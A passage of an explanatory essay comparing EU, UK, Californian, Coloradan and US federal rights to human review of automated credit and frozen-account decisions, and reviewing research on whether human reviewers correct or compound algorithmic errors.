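Whether a person has to review a frozen account, and how soon, depends largely on where the customer lives. People in the EU and the UK can demand human intervention after many automated decisions. US federal law entitles a refused borrower to reasons, but not generally to have a person reconsider the refusal. California and Colorado have their own rules. The laws differ most in the conditions a decision has to meet before the customer can demand anything.

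### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

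On its own, this would be close to the right to a human decision that Huq opposes. But a firm may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Lenders can often rely on one of these two exceptions, so a borrower usually has a right to a review. The preamble justifies the safeguards mainly by the risks of error and discrimination.

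The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many people. Of the two sisters whose loan applications failed, only the one refused by software could use the article, because a loan officer decided the other's case. But a firm can't avoid the article just by putting a clerk between the software and the customer. In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities said that the human must carry out real oversight and have the authority to change the decision, so the clerk in the loan case would not count.

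### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected credit bureaus' argument that Article 22 did not concern them because they only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In that case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender had refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret.

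The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that there would be a gap in people's protection if only the lender's refusal counted. The lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, and the bureau that understood it would owe them nothing under Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition that firms must respect even if nobody complains.

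The applicant in the loan case could therefore demand human intervention from the bureau as well as the lender. She would need both, because somebody at the bureau can mark the furniture debt as paid but can't give her a loan.

It is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. In OQ's case, the German court found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time, and a fixed cut-off like the one in the loan case has the same effect. A lender that weighed the score against income, savings and length of employment might fall outside the ruling. It would then be harder to say which company had made the decision.

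### Explaining the score

The second important judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer might not pay. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the court had to decide what that phrase means.

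The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a firm might tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the bureau could write that her score was 540 and would have been 575, above the lender's cut-off of 560, if the furniture debt had been marked as paid.

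A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that normally let firms withhold explanations to protect trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The court reasoned that people can't express a view on a decision, or contest it, without understanding it. The ability to contest a decision was the strongest argument for human review, and on the court's reading the explanation exists partly to make that review useful. Regulation B in the US requires less, since a lender need not say how a factor affected its decision.

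### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators had read "necessary" strictly, which put a lender that could easily have employed loan officers at some risk of breaking the law, and the new wording would have removed that risk.

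The change would have kept the safeguards, so a refused borrower could still have obtained human intervention. But she could no longer have argued that the lender should not have automated the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the change would make automated decisions easier to justify whenever a contract was involved.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the rewrite. According to EDRi, its first compromise draft deleted the Commission's amendment to Article 22 and the accompanying recital. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and now has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments,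 according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS, so somebody could still revive the idea. Article 22 applies unchanged until the two institutions agree on a text.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Borrowers in the EU have had a second and in some ways better right since 20 November 2026, when new rules on consumer credit began to apply. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This includes far more than decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers a computer-generated score for half an hour and then refuses the loan, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, but the directive does. It would cover both sisters as long as the officer used such a score.

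The consumer can demand human intervention from the lender, which the directive breaks down into three rights:

- She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.
- She can put her own point of view to the lender.
- She can request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that rejects a consumer's application must tell her without delay. If the assessment was automated, the lender must also tell her so and explain her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. A chatbot that showed her a score and closed the complaint would fall well short of these requirements.

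Other parts of Article 18 would help the applicant. The lender must use accurate information and verify it where necessary, and it may not base its assessment exclusively on her credit history. A refusal that depended on one old entry for a furniture debt looks hard to defend under either rule.

The stated purpose of the assessment is to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, so a reviewer can correct the assessment but can't approve a loan out of sympathy for someone who is unlikely to repay. The directive also forbids the lender to cancel a loan later because it carried out the assessment badly, unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information. This protects borrowers but gives a nervous reviewer a reason to uphold refusals, because the lender can't undo a mistaken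 approval as it can a mistaken refusal.

A directive requires national governments to pass certain laws, and doesn't normally bind a private lender by itself. A borrower in a country that has been slow to pass its law might have to rely on Article 22 instead.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to its preamble, a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone, and the software may repeat old patterns of discrimination. Three of the Act's articles concern human involvement.

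Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Article 26 requires the "deployer", here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform applicants that it uses the system.

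Neither article entitles an applicant to have these people look at her case. They might spend their time on monthly error rates and never open a file. Huq prefers this sort of protection because it focuses on the quality of the system. The lawmaker's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The applicant's own right is in Article 86, which Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces. It covers a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review.

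In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, the legal scholar Simona Demkova argues that Article 86 places the duty to explain on the wrong party. The Act is based on the assumption that deployers are best placed to understand how a system will be used, but Demkova points out that the developer knows how the system works and that a deployer may be unable to explain its influence on a decision. She gives the example of a border officer who refuses a travel authorisation after a database search. The officer could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that the search produced a match and somebody had checked it, but the traveller would still not know how to defend herself. A loan officer could do much the same by citing the score of 540. Demkova proposes reading the Act as requiring deployers to consult developers when they need to.

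This dispute may not matter much for most refused loans, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers an explanation and a review. Article 86 could add more in life and health insurance, which the directive does not cover and where the Act also treats pricing software as high-risk.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone them. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain high-risk areas and August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts. Credit scoring is in the first group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably will have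 no effect until they apply. The Commission explained the delay by saying that technical standards should be ready before the rules apply.

### The UK's change of approach

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

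The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new articles generally allow them if the firm provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has described a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The government has described the result as a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*).

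If a firm makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, without "meaningful human involvement", it must tell her about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. If a lender's program lowers an applicant's score because her bank statements show payments to a cancer clinic, the lender may leave the decision to software only if she has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or allowed by law.

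For an ordinary car loan, the change from prohibition to permission tends to make little difference, because an EU lender can often rely on the contract exception and then owes the applicant nearly the same safeguards as a British lender. When no exception applies, an EU firm must involve a person from the start, whereas a British firm can automate the decision and wait for complaints. British courts also need not follow SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK left the EU, so British applicants can be less sure of obtaining human intervention from the credit bureau.

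### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The Act does not define meaningful human involvement, except to say that firms must consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) fills the gap with a list of what the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
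- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision

The ICO wants someone to meet these criteria for every decision. If a lender makes 1,000 automated decisions and an officer checks 50 of them, the other 950 are still solely automated. People who design the system or only type in the data don't count as reviewers. The lender should also keep a record of what the human did.

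The clerk's part in the loan refusal was not meaningful by this test. The unseen reviewer who reopened the file would not change that, because human involvement has to come before the lender applies the decision. The ICO makes the same point with the example of a bank whose software sets customers' credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer objects. That bank is making automated decisions, even if its staff handle objections well.

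The test decides whether the safeguards apply at all. If an officer meets every criterion and still makes a mistake, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to contest the decision. The firm has no duty to review the decision because it involved a human earlier, even though the arguments for contestation apply to human mistakes too. The EU's directive avoids this result because its trigger does not depend on how much the officer contributed.

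The Act also specifies less about the person who intervenes after a decision than about the one who takes part in it. Its rules for the police require "meaningful human involvement" when some decisions are reconsidered. For consumers it requires only "human intervention", and leaves ministers to specify more. A lender might try to meet that requirement by having an employee confirm that the software worked as intended. That would make the right to contest a decision pointless, and the regulator could rule out this approach in its guidance.

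But that guidance is not final. The ICO published the draft in March 2026, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Firms could use the guidance, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and these would override the ICO's test.

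### California's rules and the exemption for financial data

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025 under a privacy law that voters passed in 2020, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about lending. A business must tell people in advance, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

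Few refused borrowers will get either a human decision or a human review under these rules, which appear to let the business choose between the two. The privacy law behind the rules excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. That Act covers most of what a lender collects from a loan applicant. The privacy law also excludes much of the information in credit reports. A Californian is therefore more likely to benefit from the rules when she applies for a job than when she applies for a bank loan.

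### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The legislature introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The 2024 law let banks claim compliance if they were already subject to equivalent supervision. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* points out that the replacement law drops this exemption. The replacement also has no general exemption for data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Insurers kept their own exemption because they are already covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms.

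The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives consumers rights when software "materially influences" a decision about something important, such as a loan, and the outcome is adverse. The software's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. As under the EU's directive, the consumer can have these rights even if a person made the final decision.

Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender has to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. It must also tell her how to get more information, including the kinds and sources of personal data used. She can then ask how to obtain and correct her data, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". A lender that already sends a federal notice of refusal doesn't have to send a second one, as long as the first covers everything Colorado requires.

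The bill's definition of a meaningful review is more demanding than anything in the text of the GDPR. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. She must consider relevant primary evidence available to her, which would include the receipt for the furniture debt, and she must not "default to the system output". This last requirement is good but hard to enforce, because a reviewer who upholds 95 refusals in 100 may be deferring to the software, or the software may have been right in those 95 cases.

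Colorado also deals with part of Demkova's complaint about the AI Act by requiring developers to give lenders the information reasonably necessary to make these disclosures. Developers must say so if they withhold any.

The lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue, perhaps rightly, that a $300 store card doesn't justify an hour of an officer's time. The argument would be weaker for a car loan. The consumer can't test it herself, because the bill creates no new right to sue and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming that enforcement would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

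When Colorado repealed its 2024 law, it dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessments and the mandatory risk management policies. Those requirements were meant to improve whole systems, whereas the human review that Colorado kept applies to individual cases. The legislature's stated aim is for the notices to give consumers "meaningful and understandable information", and a notice can do that even if the model behind it is badly calibrated.

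The details are still unsettled. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw found this too vague to plan around. He asked for a grace period of at least twelve months or staged deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay the law.

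### The refused car loan under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the original loan case, in which the clerk passes the score along, the software refuses the application, and the error is in the bureau's file.

| Law | Does it cover her refusal? | What she can demand | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Yes, since the clerk could change nothing | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the decision, and an explanation | The lender, and the bureau for its score |
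| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, since the assessment involved automated processing | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review | The lender |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | Probably not before December 2027 | An explanation, if no other EU law provides it | The lender |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Information, a chance to make representations and contest the decision, and human intervention | The lender, and perhaps the bureau |
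| US: federal law | Yes, but with no right to human review | Reasons for the refusal, and correction of her file | The lender for the reasons, the bureau for the file |
| California | Probably not, because of the exemption for financial data | Probably nothing | Nobody |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Correction of her data, and a review if commercially reasonable | The lender |

She is best off in the EU, where she can send the receipt to the lender and the bureau and expect a person at each to consider it. Under US federal law, she can have her file corrected and apply again, but nobody has to reopen the first application.

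The ranking changes if the problem is a frozen bank account. The Consumer Credit Directive covers only credit. The AI Act's category for credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, and Colorado's law doesn't apply to fraud prevention. The GDPR and the UK's articles can still apply, and the ICO uses a frozen account as an example of a decision that may be significant. But the GDPR generally gives a firm a month to respond to a request, and by then the customer's rent may be overdue. Lawmakers had good reason to be careful, since explaining fraud checks in detail would help thieves. That justifies limiting the explanation, but it has little bearing on how soon somebody should look at the account.

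### What none of these laws secures

A borrower who gets a human review under any of these laws may never speak to the reviewer. She can give her point of view, but a web form limited to 500 characters might satisfy that right. None of the laws expressly requires the reviewer to be someone other than the person who approved the original refusal, or the same reviewer to handle the case if the borrower writes again.

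The laws also focus much more on how a rule applied to the applicant than on whether the rule was good. Suppose the reviewer agrees that it is foolish to penalise people for buying furniture on credit. The reviewer may be able to approve this one loan, but the laws don't require the lender to give her a way to get the rule changed, or to listen if she complains about it.

The borrower also has no right to know who the reviewer is. The GDPR requires firms to publish contact details for their data protection officer, but not the officer's name. Regulation B requires some lenders to name a contact, but that contact can be an office instead of a person. Colorado requires the reviewer to be an individual designated by the lender, so the lender has to know who the reviewer is. A refused applicant there can ask for the name of the software, its version number and the company that made it, but the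 lender doesn't have to tell her who reviewed the decision.

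## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Colorado forbids reviewers to "default to the system output", and the AI Act calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias. Lawmakers evidently worry that reviewers will accept the software's output too easily. Some reviewers do, but others overrule it when it is right, and an applicant who asks for a review could get either kind of reviewer.

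### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can take two forms. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, for example by upholding a refusal because the score is 540, even though she has seen the applicant's receipt. She may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it, for example by never opening the receipt. Experts show automation bias too. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI system's wrong answer.

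In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people about to oversee an automated system were told that organisations use AI only where it is very good at the task, which makes its errors very hard to detect. But some organisations use automated systems that perform badly. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. Human review seems to have helped a great deal, though the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, and the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

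With a good system, the reviewer also has to stay alert for rare mistakes, which people do badly. If 4 per cent of refusals are wrong and she spends three minutes on each refusal, she meets a mistake about once every 75 minutes. If she misses it, she may never find out, because the applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without. If she approves someone who then defaults, her manager will probably hear about it. A reviewer who learns only from such feedback will learn to uphold refusals.

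### Overruling it for the wrong reasons

People also reject good advice through selective overriding, which means following the machine only when it agrees with their own preferences.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives a lending example in which a model marks its uncertain predictions with a yellow flag and leaves them to a human lender. If the model predicts that an applicant will default and the lender approves her anyway, the override may help someone from a group on which the model has little data, such as a woman who moved from Kenya last year. But if the model predicts that she will repay and the lender refuses her, and he does this more often to people like her, she would have been better off with the model alone.

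Researchers first studied these overrides mainly in courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that work, reports a 2019 laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but considerably worse than the algorithm alone. Judges in one study followed a pre-trial risk score 70 per cent of the time. The effect of a score may also fade. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

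*Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them, while other judges' overrides did harm. The successful judges apparently made good use of information the algorithm lacked. When researchers gave a model that information, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the other judges.

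### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The largest test involving lenders comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether professionals would correct advice that discriminated by gender or nationality.

They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 points, and chose how much to pay back. On average, applicants repaid 108 points.

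The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced the lending model's accuracy from about 92 to 85 per cent, though the researchers didn't check either figure on people outside the training data.

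Finally, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from every pair to lend to or hire. A third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. Those with the generic model knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the people they picked performed well.

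The reviewers gave the model's advice surprisingly little weight. Even when the model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, close to chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and German applicants. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women, and Italian applicants did worse as well. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with or without AI. German professionals, for instance, said they preferred German applicants, and Italian professionals said they preferred Italians.

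Gaudeul and colleagues reasonably conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. But the generic model would presumably have favoured men even more if it had decided alone, so the professionals may have reduced its discrimination without removing it. They were also choosing between strangers for a few euros, and nobody had told them to correct bias. In real lending, an officer can usually ask for more documents, and can approve both people in a pair.

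The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than AI could and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. When their sense of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first. A lender that wants its reviewers to challenge a discriminatory rule will therefore probably have to tell them to.

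### Loan officers and bankers at work

Recent field studies report better results for human reviewers. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment in which loan officers worked with an algorithm and had a structured way of disagreeing with it. The arrangement reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Nearly all the benefit came from looking harder at the limited number of files on which officer and algorithm disagreed, and the officers did not become more lenient in general.

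*Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that picks some borrowers at random for verification by its staff. This random selection lets it compare reviewed and unreviewed borrowers whose credit profiles look identical. Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The increases also predicted defaults better than the AI's prediction did alone, which the paper attributes to the reviewers' skill at spotting risk, not to the burden of the higher rates.

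The reviewers at LendingClub made the lending more accurate by finding cases in which the model had been too optimistic, and borrowers paid more as a result. An applicant who demands a review of a refusal has less to fear than one who asks for a review of an expensive loan, because the reviewer might decide that the loan should cost even more.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse, despite the fear that they would override good recommendations, and customers were more inclined to follow it when a banker had taken part. This is evidence that professionals with the power to override an AI don't always misuse it, though investment advice is a different task from reviewing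 refusals, and the bankers had no unhappy applicant in front of them.

These results are more consistent with the Joint Research Centre's than they seem. The Italian and German professionals had the same six facts as the model and could not look for others, whereas LendingClub's staff could verify what borrowers had told them.

### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies ask for checks that people are mostly unable to do, and they legitimize using faulty algorithms without fixing them.

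The second flaw is more troubling. A manager choosing a scoring program may accept a worse one because a reviewer will check the results, while customers feel safer than they are. When a wrong refusal is discovered, the manager can blame the reviewer, and the program's supplier can cite its instructions that a human should make the final decision. Front-line staff then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, which is the moral crumple zone again.

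One reply is that the fault lies in how organisations design oversight, not in oversight itself. Crootof and colleagues call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers notice that a machine lacks judgement and add a person to supply it, but forget that the combination creates new problems.

One example from Crootof and colleagues is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. Its touch-screen navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version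 of the system on other ships. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole arrangement of people and machines, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

Green doubts that better design will be enough. Explanations, for example, can make people trust an algorithm more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

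The loan officers in the experiment ASU News reported would help meet Green's first demand, so he and his critics disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly on who has to prove what. Green would not let an agency count a reviewer as a safeguard until someone had tested her. That seems right for a lender too, although the lender would have to satisfy a regulator instead of voters. His argument shows that a lender can't use the existence of reviewers to excuse a bad program, but not that it should refuse to review the applicant's receipt.

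### Reviewers who aren't there for accuracy

Only some of the nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues list concern getting decisions right. Correcting mistakes alone involves three different jobs. A reviewer might correct a factual error, such as a paid debt recorded as unpaid. She might notice that a sound rule doesn't suit a particular case, as a doctor would if software assumed that a Jehovah's Witness would accept a blood transfusion. Or she might correct a bias that is statistically accurate but unjust. A reviewer who is good at finding factual errors may be bad at correcting this kind of bias.

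Suppose another woman was correctly refused because her rent takes up most of her income. The reviewer upholds the refusal but explains that paying off one credit card would bring her within the limit. An accuracy audit would record no change, even though she now knows what to do next.

Some evidence suggests that people value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. But people cared far more about whether the decision-maker had gathered the data for that decision or obtained it from a third party that collects data in bulk. If this applies to credit, a lender that relies on a bureau's file may gain little legitimacy by adding a human reviewer.

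Crootof and colleagues separate two claims about dignity. The stronger is that a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. The weaker, which they find more palatable, is that a human reviewer matters because of what she makes possible, such as considering the affected person's circumstances or letting that person contest the result. Under the weaker claim, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it does nothing for anyone's dignity.

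The reviewer can't explain much either. If she doesn't know why the software refused the loan, any reasons she gives are made up afterwards. If customers are readier to accept what a banker has approved, as they were at the savings bank, her presence could persuade them to accept a bad decision as easily as a good one. A lender may reasonably employ reviewers to explain decisions, but it should then check whether customers understood the explanation, and stop citing those reviewers as proof that its refusals are accurate.

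### Ten thousand refusals a month

How many mistakes reviewers catch depends heavily on how much time they have and on who appeals. A hypothetical lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants a month, and 4 per cent of the refusals are wrong, so there are 400 wrong refusals and 9,600 correct ones.

A reviewer who spends three minutes on a file sees little beyond the data the software used, and reverses 20 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach her. With thirty minutes, she can read the applicant's letter and phone the furniture shop, and she reverses 75 per cent. In both cases she also reverses 2 per cent of the correct refusals. Suppose one applicant in ten appeals, whether or not the refusal was wrong, so that 40 wrong refusals and 960 correct ones reach her.

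| Review | Files | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes, every refusal | 10,000 | 500 | 80 | 192 |
| Thirty minutes, every refusal | 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 192 |
| Three minutes, appeals only | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 19 |
| Thirty minutes, appeals only | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 19 |

A quick look at every refusal takes 500 hours and leaves the lender with 112 more mistakes than before. Spending the same 500 hours on proper reviews of the appeals leaves it with 11 fewer than before. Reading every file properly works best, but it would take about 31 full-time staff.

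The reason is that correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. If *e* is the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's chance of reversing a wrong one and *f* her chance of reversing a correct one, a review of files picked at random reduces mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here this means *c* must be more than 24 times *f*. The three-minute reviewer is only 10 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one, while the thirty-minute reviewer is 37.5 times as likely. The test gets harder to pass as the software improves. If only 1 per cent of refusals were wrong, *c* would have to be more than 99 times *f*, and even the thirty-minute reviewer would add more mistakes than they corrected.

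Even the careful review of appeals leaves 370 people wrongly refused, mostly because they never appealed. Suppose the lender sends clearer notices, which state that an unpaid debt to a furniture shop caused the refusal. People who know they paid the debt become more likely to appeal, and people who know they didn't become less likely. If 40 per cent of the wrongly refused appeal, and 8 per cent of the others, the reviewers get 928 files. At thirty minutes each, they spend 464 hours, correct 120 wrong refusals and reverse 15 correct ones. The lender makes four times as many corrections as before in fewer staff hours, and *c* now has to exceed less than 5 times *f*, down from 24 times.

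It is uncertain whether real notices could achieve this. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested several ways of explaining an algorithm's credit decisions to consumers. The type of explanation significantly affected how well people could judge a decision, but the effect differed between errors in the data and flaws in the algorithm's logic. A notice that helps people find a false debt in their data may therefore not help them recognise a bad rule in the algorithm.

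The table also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some do more harm than others. A wrongful refusal may lead to an applicant losing her job, while a wrongful approval may cost the lender several thousand dollars and leave the borrower with a debt she can't pay. A lender that cared mainly about wrongful refusals might accept the 192 bad approvals, but it would be choosing to lend to people it expected to default.

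### What makes a review worth having

A reviewer helps most when she can learn something that wasn't in the software's data. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an account by the German research institute HIIG of how bank staff and risk analysts work with credit models, finds human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases. A lender can send her those cases, appeals that contain new evidence, and files in which an officer's assessment differs from the model's.

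A reviewer also needs enough time and the freedom to use it. If her target is 20 files an hour, she has three minutes for each, even if her job description calls for independent judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several requirements, including that overseers know they may override the system and can see how confident it is, what drove its output and what its limits are. It adds that overriding must not harm their careers when managers measure how many files they get through.

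The same work recommends training people on cases that the trainers know to be wrong. A lender could continue this after training. If it added 50 files with known errors and 500 known to be correct to the queue each month, without telling reviewers which they were, it could estimate both *c* and *f*. These test files would also give reviewers some of the feedback that Gaudeul and colleagues' participants lacked.

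This works for checking whether somebody has paid a debt, but less well for judging fairness, because people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may define fairness by one statistical measure, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and on judges' intuition. If an overseer accepts a result that meets the developer's measure but arguably breaks the law, it is hard to say whether she gave in to automation bias or simply agreed with the developer's definition.

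Somebody also has to check the reviewers' decisions. A lender can compare the applicants each officer approves against the software's advice with those he refuses, and ask him about any pattern. When several reversals have the same cause, the lender can fix it. If the rule about furniture credit causes 100 of the 400 wrong refusals, removing it helps more people than three months of careful appeals did before the new notices.

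### How firms say they use human involvement

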